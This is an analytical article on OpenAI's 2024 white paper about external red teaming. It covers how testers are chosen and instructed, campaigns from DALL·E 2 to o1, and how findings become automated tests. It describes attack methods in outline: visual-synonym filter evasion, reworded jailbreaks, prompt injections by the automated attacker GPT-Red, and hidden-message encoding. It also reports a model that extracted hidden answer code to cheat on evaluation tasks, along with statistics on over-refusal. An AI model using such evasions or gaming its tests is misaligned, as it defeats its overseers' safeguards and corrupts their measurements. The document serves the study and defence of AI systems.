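# OpenAI's 2024 white paper on its external red teaming

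## What the white paper is and the testing it looks back on

In artificial intelligence, red teaming is a structured effort to find harmful outputs, flaws or dangerous abilities in a system by probing it. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has brought in outsiders for this work since 2022. On 21 November 2024 it published *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which describes how the company picks its testers, which versions of a model it lets them use, what it asks them to write down and what it does with their findings. The paper is for companies that build or deploy AI, people who design tests of AI, and policymakers. It also appeared on the preprint server arXiv in early 2025.

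The white paper is an insiders' account by Lama Ahmad, Sandhini Agarwal, Michael Lampe and Pamela Mishkin. Ahmad led OpenAI's external assessments of the impact of its systems, and she and Mishkin had co-written the risk document that OpenAI released with its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022.

### Red teaming and its varieties

AI developers adopted red teaming from cybersecurity. *What is Red Teaming?*, a short paper from the Frontier Model Forum, describes a cybersecurity red team as a group that mounts realistic attacks on a computer system to find its weak points and to learn what a real adversary could do and might want. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It defines AI red teaming as a structured search for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats", and OpenAI used the same wording in its *Response to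 NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency.

Red teaming has a looser meaning in AI than in cybersecurity because it does not require an attacker. An ordinary user can ask an innocent question and get a dangerous or biased answer, and OpenAI counts the search for such cases as red teaming too. Ahmad made the same point in a talk summarised in OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024) and included plain inaccuracy among the things testers look for.

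Ahmad and colleagues themselves quote another definition, from the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", often done under controlled conditions and alongside the developer. It also told the standards agency, NIST, to write guidelines for red teaming, and OpenAI made its submission to try to shape them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, two months after the white paper came out, so the definition no longer has legal force.

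The white paper is about external red teams, which consist of people whom a company invites in, usually because they know a field that its own staff do not. An internal red team consists of the company's own staff, who can start early and can work where trade secrets or legal problems keep outsiders away. Microsoft, for example, used a large internal team to test GPT-4, the OpenAI language model that it built into its Bing search engine. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 20 Microsoft specialists in law, policy, security and engineering probed the raw model, and more than 50 later probed Bing Chat in weekly rounds.

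Red teams also differ in method, and OpenAI uses manual, automated and mixed testing. In manual testing, people write the prompts and judge the replies. In automated testing, another AI model or a template produces the prompts, and a classifier (a model that sorts outputs into categories such as allowed and disallowed) often grades the replies. In mixed testing, people write a first batch of prompts and a model generates more from it.

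OpenAI released a second paper on the same day, about automated red teaming. According to OpenAI's announcement of both papers, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), automated attackers tended either to repeat a trick that already worked or to come up with new attacks that failed. To fix this, OpenAI's researchers use one model to brainstorm goals, such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car, and train a separate model to reach them. They reward the second model both for achieving each goal and for attacking in a way unlike its earlier attempts. OpenAI presents this as a complement to human testers, who supply variety and judgement while the machine supplies volume.

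### Why OpenAI asks outsiders

Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for external red teaming.

- **Finding new risks.** A new model may do things that nobody planned for. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice.
- **Stress testing safeguards.** OpenAI calls its safeguards mitigations. Some sit in the model itself, such as trained refusals, and others sit around it, such as filters and monitoring. Testers try to get past them, as they did with DALL·E by swapping forbidden words for innocent ones that produce the same picture.
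- **Adding expert knowledge.** Some outputs only a specialist can judge. For the o1 models, which OpenAI built for harder reasoning, scientists assessed how well the models could draw up protocols for biological experiments, and where their advice on laboratory safety fell short.
- **Independent assessment.** Outside experts contribute to the company's judgement of risk, which the authors expect to reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest" and so to make the results easier to trust.

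Independent assessment is the only purpose for which the white paper gives no example from a campaign. It also depends on different things from the other purposes. A chemist can recognize a dangerous answer no matter who pays her, but whether her presence makes the company's conclusions more trustworthy depends on who chose her, what she was free to examine and who decides what is published.

OpenAI finds outside testers most useful when something about the system is new. This may be a jump in ability, as with o1, a new way of using the system, such as DALL·E's feature for editing part of a picture, or access to new tools, such as running code. In these cases no reliable benchmark exists yet, and OpenAI may not have enough experience with the system to know what a good one would measure, but an expert who is free to explore the system can still learn a good deal in a few hours.

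### The campaigns from DALL·E 2 to o1

The white paper calls each of these efforts a campaign, meaning one round of red teaming with a set scope, aimed at a particular model, system or issue. It traces the external campaigns back to DALL·E 2. OpenAI had made preliminary risk assessments before that, for the text generator GPT-3 and the code-writing model Codex, but companies were already using GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still probing it for bias. Agarwal, later a co-author of the white paper, conceded in 2021 that this might have to change, as Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) recounts.

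In February 2022, before releasing DALL·E 2, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws. Ahmad told the broadcaster KQED that they came from universities and civil society organisations, and that their concerns included disinformation, bias, violent content and harmful imagery around children. One of their main suggestions was to give only trusted users access at first. OpenAI took the advice, and Vox reported that the initial group was about 400 people, none of whom could use the images commercially.

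The tight limit lasted only weeks. The preview opened in April, and by 18 May, when OpenAI posted its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), users had made more than 3 million images and the company was about to admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. Even so, the testers had influenced the release plan itself, which is more significant than improving a filter.

Red teaming GPT-4 was a larger undertaking. OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022 and looked for people in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, economics, law, education and healthcare. Accounts differ on how many people it recruited. OpenAI gave the number as more than 50 experts when it released the model in March 2023. The Frontier Model Forum counted 41 researchers and industry professionals in its case study of the same campaign. Murgia (2023) put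 the number at 50 in *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article. The higher figures may include people OpenAI consulted who did not test the model themselves, but none of the accounts explains the difference.

Murgia spoke to more than a dozen of the testers and reported that the experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months. Most of those she interviewed were paid about $100 an hour. If 50 people worked on those terms, the testing took between 500 and 2,000 hours in total and cost between $50,000 and $200,000 in fees. At 2,000 hours, that is about a year of full-time work for one person, spread across a dozen or so fields.

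The testers did find serious problems in those hours. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. When it had tools to access scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, the model also found a place to have the compound made. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations had not expected GPT-4 to give such detailed help with a cyberattack on military systems. She and other security testers told Murgia that the model's answers became considerably safer over the months.

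Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi and still found overt stereotypes in the later versions. She also found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. The testers' impressions are not measurements, but they suggest that OpenAI had more success with plainly dangerous requests than with bias. The make-up of the group may have made bias harder to address, since most of the testers came from the United States and Europe and only one, the Nairobi lawyer Boru Gollo, came from Africa.

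OpenAI published a summary of the results in a system card, the report on risks, tests and safeguards that it issues with a model. It did the same for GPT-4 with vision, which can take images as input, and then for DALL·E 3 in October 2023. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a narrower campaign than GPT-4's, covering weapons-related risks, misinformation, sexual imagery, and bias in how the model depicted people. OpenAI left out self-replication and the use of tools because it did not think an image generator changed those risks much. The testers used both ChatGPT and the API, the interface for software developers. The two did not always have the same safeguards, so the same request could produce different results.

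Besides red teaming DALL·E 3, OpenAI ran an early trial with a small number of users and analysed more than 100,000 of their requests. About 3,500 of the resulting images contained public figures, some of whom users had not asked for by name. The red team had already seen this behaviour, but the trial showed how often public figures appeared in real use, which a handful of experts could not have established. OpenAI responded with refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a filter on finished images.

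Until then, OpenAI had assembled a new group for each major release. In September 2023 it opened applications for a standing pool, the Red Teaming Network. OpenAI wanted experts it could call on at any stage of a product's life, and it hoped members would also exchange methods and findings between campaigns. The call listed 26 fields, including anthropology, child safety, finance, linguistics and steganography (hiding messages inside other content) as well as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. Applicants did not need experience with AI, but OpenAI asked for expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest. It gave priority to geographic spread, which the GPT-4 group had lacked.

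Members of the Network might work as little as five hours a year and would not work on every model. OpenAI would pay them for the projects they joined. Applications closed on 1 December 2023. The Network lets OpenAI call on a broad range of people at short notice, but five hours is not long to get to know an unfamiliar model, so the Network's value depends heavily on how well OpenAI matches people to tasks. OpenAI called the work a complement to "externally specified governance practices, such as third party audits".

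The last two campaigns that the white paper draws on, both from 2024, tested GPT-4o and the o1 models. The GPT-4o campaign ran in four phases. The o1 campaign included scientific risks, the planning of real-world attacks and attempts to get around the safeguards.

### A guide more than a history

Most of the white paper is advice. Ahmad and colleagues discuss the decisions involved in running a campaign and the advantages and drawbacks of giving testers different versions of a model. An appendix lists sixteen areas to test, from natural sciences to persuasion, with starting questions for each. They use OpenAI's campaigns as examples, usually for a sentence or two, and nearly always to describe a success in which testers found a problem and OpenAI fixed it or built a test for it.

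The white paper does not state, for any campaign, how many people took part, how long they worked, how many problems they found or how many of those OpenAI fixed. The figures above for DALL·E 2 and GPT-4 all come from other sources. The paper also does not analyse a campaign that failed, for instance one in which testers missed a flaw that users found soon after release. It frankly lists limitations, including the cost of the work, the strain on people who spend their days with disturbing material and the speed at which findings go out of date, but it does not tie any of these to a particular model.

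The omission seems to be a matter of policy as much as space. The white paper suggests that a developer might disclose which versions were tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions, but it does not include counts of findings or fixes. A company could follow that advice fully without telling readers how many serious problems its testers found or how many remained at release.

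## How testers, model versions and instructions are chosen

### Deciding what to look for

Before outsiders see a model, OpenAI's own teams decide which risks to prioritise. Ahmad and colleagues call this step threat modelling, which means setting out who might cause what harm to whom, and how. The teams consider early test results that point to new abilities, subjects on which earlier models broke the content policy, and how they expect people to use the product. Ideally, each area of testing has a starting hypothesis that answers the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

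Company staff first list the areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know how the model was developed. Outside testers then widen the list or make it more specific. OpenAI worked this way on GPT-4. The model's system card, appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), describes how the company guessed which areas were riskiest, tested those, and adjusted before the next round.

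The white paper's appendix gives examples of the questions testers start from. In the natural sciences, they ask what the model can now do and where this changes the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise involved in something dangerous. In healthcare, they ask whether the model's answers have become over-confident and whether it invents more citations. For violence and self-harm, they ask whether the model refuses. It takes a chemist to judge whether an answer would save a poisoner months of work, but almost anyone can recognise a refusal, and so can a classifier. OpenAI therefore decides for each area whether to use people or an existing benchmark, depending on how much it trusts the benchmark.

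Most of the questions in the appendix cover only the "risks of what", so a tester checking whether a model has become more persuasive on sensitive topics must decide whether to play a political campaigner or a fraudster. Ahmad and colleagues call the questions illustrative and want testers to help shape them. But OpenAI also uses the insiders' first list to decide whom to recruit, so if the insiders overlook an area, the company may never invite the person who would have noticed.

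### Matching testers to the model

When choosing testers for GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act on its own and seek power. For DALL·E 3, it put more weight on testers who understood misleading images and bias in how pictures represent people. The white paper lists education, gender, age, location and language, as well as professional background, as things to vary among testers. Besides individual experts, a developer can bring in academic groups or firms that specialise in red teaming, or open the model to the public with prizes for successful attacks.

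OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that its choice of testers had introduced biases. It picked people for their research or work experience in the risk areas, which favoured those with advanced degrees or careers in industry. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK. OpenAI thought this had probably affected how testers interpreted some risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its way of finding researchers favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". Recruiting the same kinds of professional in more countries would leave much of that last bias in place.

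### Four levels of access

Testers can only find the flaws of the version in front of them. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four versions that a company might provide.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | The model's underlying abilities, early enough to influence its training | Hard to use and less helpful, so it may not show everything the model could do; may need building specially |
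| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold, and what later training has added to the model's abilities | Safety differs from that of the final product |
| Before release, with safeguards in and around the model | Whether outer layers such as filters hold | May lack the policy enforcement and monitoring of the live service |
| The released product | How the whole system behaves, including enforcement and any connected tools | Users already have it |

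The choice of model version is mostly a choice of when to test. Early findings can still change the model, but some will be out of date by launch because the company has added a safeguard or the model has become more capable. Testing the released product covers what people actually use, but they are exposed to its flaws before testers find them.

The earliest versions of a model can be hard to test. A base model has learned only to predict the next word in a text, and developers then train it further, in a step called post-training, to follow instructions. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model "proved challenging for domain expert red teamers to use effectively". A toxicologist who cannot get clear answers from a model learns little about its abilities in toxicology. The experts instead worked with an early version that followed instructions but had few safeguards, and later with versions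 that included safeguards OpenAI was testing.

This suggests that the white paper's first row groups together training a model to be helpful and training it to refuse. A developer can do the first without the second, and OpenAI now does so for some of its internal tests. The system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, describes research versions that OpenAI trained to answer even when the answer would be unsafe (OpenAI, 2025). Such a version shows a model's dangerous abilities much better than a base model does. The remaining drawbacks are that it takes extra work to make and is risky to let outsiders use.

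### Instructions, interfaces and records

OpenAI's instructions to testers may describe the model and its existing safeguards, name the priority risks, and explain how to use the testing tool and record results. When the aim is to discover new risks, testers often get open-ended instructions and explore as they like. For more structured work, OpenAI may fix the subject, the threat model and the form of the report in advance.

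The interface also affects how testers work. With the API, a tester can write a program that sends the model hundreds of prompts. The consumer product lets testers see what an ordinary user would see. OpenAI has also used specialised platforms that display several responses side by side with set questions about each, which makes comparison quick but gives testers less freedom to explore.

OpenAI asks testers to document each finding, usually in a set format. A typical record contains either the prompt and response or the whole conversation, the category of risk, a severity rating (such as low, medium or high) and a note on how the tester chose the rating. The note matters because two experts can rate the same answer "medium" for different reasons. Ahmad and colleagues expect these formats to need revision as models hold longer conversations and operate other software.

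Both tight and loose instructions for testers have drawbacks. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), pointed out that vague instructions avoid steering testers towards problems the organisers already have in mind, but may produce findings with little relevance to real use. They also noted that testers short of time tended to return to whatever subject yielded harmful answers most easily.

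Two years later, some of the same researchers tried to measure the effect of instructions in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026). They took instructions from five real exercises and had an AI model rewrite them for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. They then had an AI attacker write 100 prompts from each set and tried every prompt on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. Definitions of harm lowered the success rate, from 18.7% without them to 15.1% with them. Switching to a different kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching to a different target model (1.31).

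The attacker in this experiment was a machine, and human experts may be less sensitive to wording. The figures for examples and definitions are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers took both features from the five original texts, which differed in other ways too. The result for the kind of harm is stronger evidence because the researchers varied the harm deliberately. If that result also holds for human testers, a campaign that finds few problems in some area may have given its testers the wrong instructions, and readers cannot tell without seeing them. Feffer and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose the instructions or at least describe them. The white paper calls instructions a critical part of the method but does not include them in its list of things a developer might disclose.

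### GPT-4o as a worked example

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives the fullest public description of an OpenAI red teaming campaign from the white paper's period. It reports that more than 100 external testers tested the model between early March and late June 2024. They looked for unexpected abilities, assessed new risks and tried to break the safeguards, especially those for spoken conversation.

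In the first phase, ten people tested early snapshots that accepted speech and text, one exchange at a time. In the second, 30 people tested a model that had its first safeguards, could also take in images and could hold longer conversations. The third phase had 65 testers, improved safeguards and a model that could also produce images. All of them used an internal tool. In the last phase, 65 people used the iPhone app's voice mode to talk in real time to near-final versions and compare their performance. The four phases had 170 places in total, so many testers probably took part in more than one.

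This follows the white paper's advice closely. A small group explored the model first, while it was easy to change, and the larger groups started once there were safeguards to attack. Moving to the app at the end also let testers use the voice mode as customers would. But external testing of the API was still under way when OpenAI published the card on 8 August.

The campaign did much to correct the geographical bias that OpenAI had admitted for GPT-4. Together, the testers spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. But OpenAI did not break the testing down by country or language, so these figures don't show where the testers lived or which languages they tested in. A Swahili speaker with a background in Kenya may live in California and have tested only in English.

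OpenAI did less about the professional bias. The testers reported expertise in much the same fields that OpenAI had listed in its call for the Red Teaming Network, nearly all of them academic subjects or professional specialisms. Choosing testers this way is reasonable for a search that depends on expertise, but it leaves out most of the people who would use a voice assistant. The *GPT-4o System Card* also names individual red teamers, so readers could look up their careers.

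*STAR* (2024), which describes another red teaming project, reports its participants' ethnicity, gender, age, religion and disability status, along with the 1,614 hours they spent attacking models. Of the participants, 24.3% were Black or African American, and all lived in the United States. OpenAI's group was almost certainly more international, but *STAR* gives readers more information for judging who was missing.

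### o1 and the blind comparison

The o1 campaign was shorter, running from early August to mid-September 2024. Its testers included organisations as well as individuals. In the first o1 system card, dated 12 September, OpenAI (2024) lists the areas as natural sciences, cybersecurity, international security and attack planning, content policy, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Testers used the API or a tool for sampling the model's responses.

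OpenAI asked only some testers to act as attackers. The scientists used o1 for ordinary scientific tasks and noticed what it left out, such as warnings about explosion hazards. They also found a couple of prompts with both peaceful and harmful uses that o1-preview, the early release of the model, answered correctly and GPT-4o had not. Specialists in international security wrote prompts about planning attacks. Partner organisations ran automated attacks that reworded requests the models had refused. These were much harder to resist. o1-preview resisted them 44% of the time, and the smaller o1-mini only 15%.

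OpenAI also had red teamers compare o1 with GPT-4o in a blind test. The o3-mini system card describes a similar, later test from January 2025. Red teamers wrote prompts that they expected to produce harmful answers, and an interface showed them unlabelled replies from GPT-4o, o1 and a near-final o3-mini. They used their own expertise to judge the safety of each reply, and could also answer that replies were equally safe or that they did not know. Other red teamers and an outside data-labelling company then rated the same conversations.

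OpenAI used the ratings to calculate win rates, which estimate how often raters would find one model safer than another. The win rate for o1 over GPT-4o was 71.8% based on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts, 82.8% based on those from the other red teamers, and 82.4% based on those from the labelling company. Raters found o3-mini and o1 almost equally safe.

Blinding the testers is clearly better than asking for their impressions, since nobody could favour the newer model because of its name. But OpenAI counted only conversations in which someone saw at least one unsafe reply, so the win rates compare the models' safety only on hard cases and do not measure how often o1 was dangerous. Part of o1's advantage also came from refusing more often. It refused 63.5% of the requests, compared with 34.2% for GPT-4o, and OpenAI notes that not every request deserved a refusal. The prompt writers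 gave o1 a smaller margin, perhaps because they could better judge whether an answer would have helped someone do harm, though OpenAI does not explain the difference in the card.

### Standards, and the campaigns of 2025 and 2026

These campaigns differ in length, staffing and method, and the field has no standard to measure them against. Feffer and colleagues (2024) examined six red teaming exercises, including GPT-4's, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, how to structure it or how to judge its success, and no standard for reporting it. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output. In all six, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but the researchers criticise companies and regulators for treating such a loosely defined activity as an answer to every safety concern.

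Ahmad and colleagues cite the study when they concede that red teaming is no panacea, and they thank Feffer for comments. They also address many of the questions it proposes for organisers, including those about threat models, team composition and access. They leave some unanswered, including how a company would know that a campaign had succeeded and whether testers had as much time and computing power as a real attacker. The white paper calls for outside bodies to set risk thresholds but does not suggest any.

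OpenAI's later system cards fill some gaps. According to the GPT-5 card, as quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop in August 2025, over 400 external testers and experts did more than 9,000 hours of work. That is about 22 hours each, within the range for GPT-4's testers, so total hours grew because OpenAI used more testers. The priorities included planning violent attacks, biological weapons, jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). These all involve misusing or attacking the model, a narrower focus than the range of fields OpenAI recruited from for GPT-4.

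OpenAI's testers have also become more varied. For o3-mini, OpenAI put a near-final version on a public attack platform run by the security firm Gray Swan, where an average of 3.6% of users' attacks succeeded. It also used jailbreaks that the data company Scale had collected from human testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes targeted red teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology, and separately mentions feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners. The card's section on external red teaming campaigns is less than a page long and appears under cyber safeguards, beside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

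In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had tested GPT-6 Astra through internal and external jailbreak testing and new rounds of attacks by its own automated red teamers. One of these systems, presented in *GPT-Red* (2026), had a higher average success rate than human red teamers in OpenAI's tests, though OpenAI cautions that this does not make it better in every setting.

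## How findings become repeatable tests, and what those tests miss

A red teamer's report describes an exchange with one version of a model, and OpenAI may replace that version within weeks. But the company can turn the report into an automated evaluation, a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring the answers, and run it on every later model without calling the testers back.

### From a tester's report to a test

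After a red teaming campaign, OpenAI first has to decide whether a finding is a problem. According to Ahmad and colleagues, staff check which examples an existing policy covers and whether the model broke that policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. They draw on the company's usage policies, its content filter and the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should act.

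A repeatable test needs many prompts and a way to score the answers. A language model writes variations on the red teamers' prompts until there are enough to measure how often something goes wrong. A classifier or a set of written rules then checks each answer against the behaviour OpenAI wants. Some policies can't be tested this way, such as those OpenAI enforces by monitoring accounts, because no single answer shows whether the monitoring works.

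Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. They don't describe such a disagreement or how OpenAI settled it. The order of the steps leaves the final decision to OpenAI, so a finding it considers harmless is unlikely to become a test.

Microsoft's red team distinguishes more sharply between exploring and measuring. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming is different from safety benchmarking, and that people remain crucial even though automation widens coverage. OpenAI can use an automated evaluation to measure how common a problem is only after someone has found it.

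### Visual synonyms in DALL·E

Red teamers found that they could get sexually explicit pictures out of DALL·E 2 by using visual synonyms, which are harmless words for things that look like what the banned words describe. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. A year later, testing showed that early versions of DALL·E 3 had the same weakness, which is a good reason to keep a test and rerun it.

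A filter that checks only the text of a request will always struggle with visual synonyms, because each word is harmless on its own. OpenAI therefore used several layers of protection for DALL·E 3. ChatGPT could refuse or rewrite a request, a classifier and lists of blocked words screened the text, and another classifier checked the finished image, which works regardless of how the user phrased the request.

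To test the system, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate new prompts from the red teamers' originals. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether ChatGPT had refused each bad request or rewritten it enough. ChatGPT itself ran on GPT-4, so one model wrote much of the test, handled the requests and graded the results. Nazneen Rajani, whose earlier guide to red teaming the white paper cites, objected in MIT Technology Review to using GPT-4 to test itself. The objection seems right to me in this case because if GPT-4 does not recognise a euphemism, it may leave it out of the test and also fail to penalise ChatGPT for letting it through. Prompts written by people help fill gaps in the test but do not correct the grading.

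Tests built from synthetic prompts can also miss failures that real requests expose. OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 with 500 prompts, written by GPT-4, that asked for pictures of public figures. The early version showed a public figure in 2.5% of its images, and the launch version showed none. OpenAI then tried the launch version on 500 requests from early users that it already knew were likely to produce such pictures. The safeguards refused well over half of these requests, but about 0.7% of the 500 still produced pictures of public figures.

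OpenAI scored successive versions of its classifier for sexual images by AUC, the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen sexual image above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 50, and a perfect classifier 100.

| Version of the classifier | Red team set | Data from early users |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.4 | 63.7 |
| Better training settings | 99.3 | 73.9 |
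| Cleaner labels | 99.1 | 81.1 |
| More clean data | 98.8 | 82.6 |
| Added composite images | 98.8 | 85.1 |

The baseline seemed to need little more work when tested on the red team set, but it scored not far above guessing on early users' data. Later work raised the score on that data by more than 21 points. Anyone choosing a version by its red team score would have stopped at the one in the second row.

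The table shows that a high score on this red team set was little indication of performance on early users' images. It does not show that red teamers' prompts in general are a poor guide to ordinary use, because OpenAI does not explain what the set contains, who wrote the prompts or how explicit the images were. If most of the images were blatantly explicit, any competent classifier would score well.

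A much smaller set of 64 sexual images, many with only a small offensive area, was more revealing. The baseline classifier caught one of them. OpenAI made training images by pasting a sexual picture into part of a harmless one. It also pasted harmless pictures into harmless ones so that the classifier wouldn't just learn to detect pasting. With these and other changes, including checking three sections of each picture, the classifier caught 50 of the 64.

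### The user's own voice

GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice, which could help with fraud or impersonation and was plainly not how the product should work. It did not look like a typical policy violation, though, because nobody had asked for anything forbidden. OpenAI decided that the model should speak only in preset voices recorded with actors. It trained the model to do so and built a classifier that checks the audio output and stops the conversation if the voice changes.

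The *GPT-4o System Card* gives the classifier's precision in English as 0.96 and its recall as 1.0. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that contained a wrong voice, so about four of every 100 flagged conversations were cut off when nothing was wrong. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and in OpenAI's tests it caught all of them. Precision was slightly lower in other languages, at 0.95, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was disconnecting more conversations than necessary.

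In everyday use, far more than four in 100 alarms could be false, because precision depends on how common the problem is. Suppose the test had equal numbers of good and bad conversations. A precision of 0.96 would then mean the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the good ones. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, 100,000 conversations would produce 100 correct alarms and about 4,000 false ones. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI did not publish the mix in its test, but it did describe the imitation as rare.

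Ahmad and colleagues also say the variety of voices in the red team data helped OpenAI test how GPT-4o handles different accents. OpenAI used a speech generator to put standard benchmark questions to the model in 27 voices from a wide range of countries. GPT-4o did only slightly worse with these than with OpenAI's preset voices. Generated speech makes such tests easy to run, but OpenAI cautioned that it may not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over each other. The 27 voice samples were also all in English, although the testers had spoken many languages.

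### GPT-4 and Base64

Red teamers also discovered that GPT-4 could convert text to and from formats such as Base64, which represents data as a string of ordinary characters. Any programmer can decode Base64, but the finding led OpenAI to investigate whether GPT-4 could encrypt or compress text so that another model could recover it.

In this case the testers' main contribution was the question of whether two models can exchange a hidden message, rather than a set of prompts. A test for refusals would not answer that question, which is about what the models are able to do. Ahmad and colleagues do not report the results, so readers can't tell whether the ability turned out to be a serious risk.

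### Staleness, cost and expertise

Ahmad and colleagues admit that findings go stale as models change, that red teaming is expensive, and that stronger models need more knowledgeable judges. Automated tests help most with the first problem. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, reran its benchmark of requests for help in evading screening on an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the outer filters switched off. Earlier models had refused such requests under similar conditions, but this one rarely did. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in only one layer of protection. Without the earlier models' results, the fault would have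 been harder to recognise as a step backwards.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. For the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, OpenAI ran its standard set of disallowed requests and a harder set it had created to measure further progress. By July 2026, its latest model scored above 97% on several of its prompt injection tests for browsing and developer tools. A test that every new model passes can still reveal a regression, but it can't show which of two passing models is safer.

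Automation also makes testing cheaper, but mainly for companies that have already paid for expert red teaming. Ahmad and colleagues present reusable tests as a way to get more from that investment, and they concede that organisations with less money may be unable to do this kind of red teaming at scale. Those organisations would benefit if OpenAI shared its tests, but Ahmad and colleagues do not offer this in the white paper.

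The need for expert judges is the hardest of the three to automate away. Even tasks with automatic scoring can need human judgement. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A program that only checked the answer would have counted this as a success.

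### Training a model to attack

The automated attacker in OpenAI's companion paper is trained by reinforcement learning. It tries an attack, gets a score, and gradually learns to do what scores well, with rewards for both success and variety. OpenAI's content filters detect whether the target model produced something harmful, and rules written for each goal check whether it was the harm the attacker was supposed to elicit. OpenAI says the resulting attacks can be used both to test models and to train them.

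GPT-Red, which OpenAI presented in July 2026, took this much further. OpenAI trained it at the same time as a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used attacks generated by GPT-Red directly in training GPT-5.6, whereas in the white paper people supplied the first examples and the findings mostly led to tests and safeguards.

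*GPT-Red* reports that its system successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of an earlier prompt injection contest, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The system also got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel another customer's order. An early version discovered a new kind of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

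OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That number is less informative about other attackers, because OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI tested the model on scenarios it had held back from training, which rules out simple memorisation, but the attacker was the same. Prompt injection also suits automation unusually well, because a program can easily check whether an agent sent a file or changed a price, but not whether medical advice was subtly misleading. OpenAI says it will keep using human and third-party red teamers alongside GPT-Red.

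### Harms that prompts don't reveal

Even a perfect set of prompts would leave out much of what happens when people use a model. In MIT Technology Review's article on the two papers, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, raised the problem of testing general-purpose models. A developer can test a medical assistant against the needs of a clinic, but ChatGPT's uses are not limited in this way. Ahmad replied that OpenAI cannot cover every use. That is true, so companies building products on OpenAI's models have to do some of the testing themselves.

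The white paper cites *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society. In it, Friedler, Singh and colleagues describe red teaming as a search for ways a system doesn't work as intended. A red teamer looking for bad answers would miss harms that arise when a system works as intended, such as when an employer uses an accurate model to monitor staff more closely.

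Data & Society later studied red teaming with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit group. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three public red teaming events. One of their main conclusions, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Red Teaming for Public Interest AI*, is that red teaming can be more effective when it shapes a system still in development. OpenAI partly meets that condition by giving testers early snapshots of its models, but it has already decided to build a model by the time testers see it.

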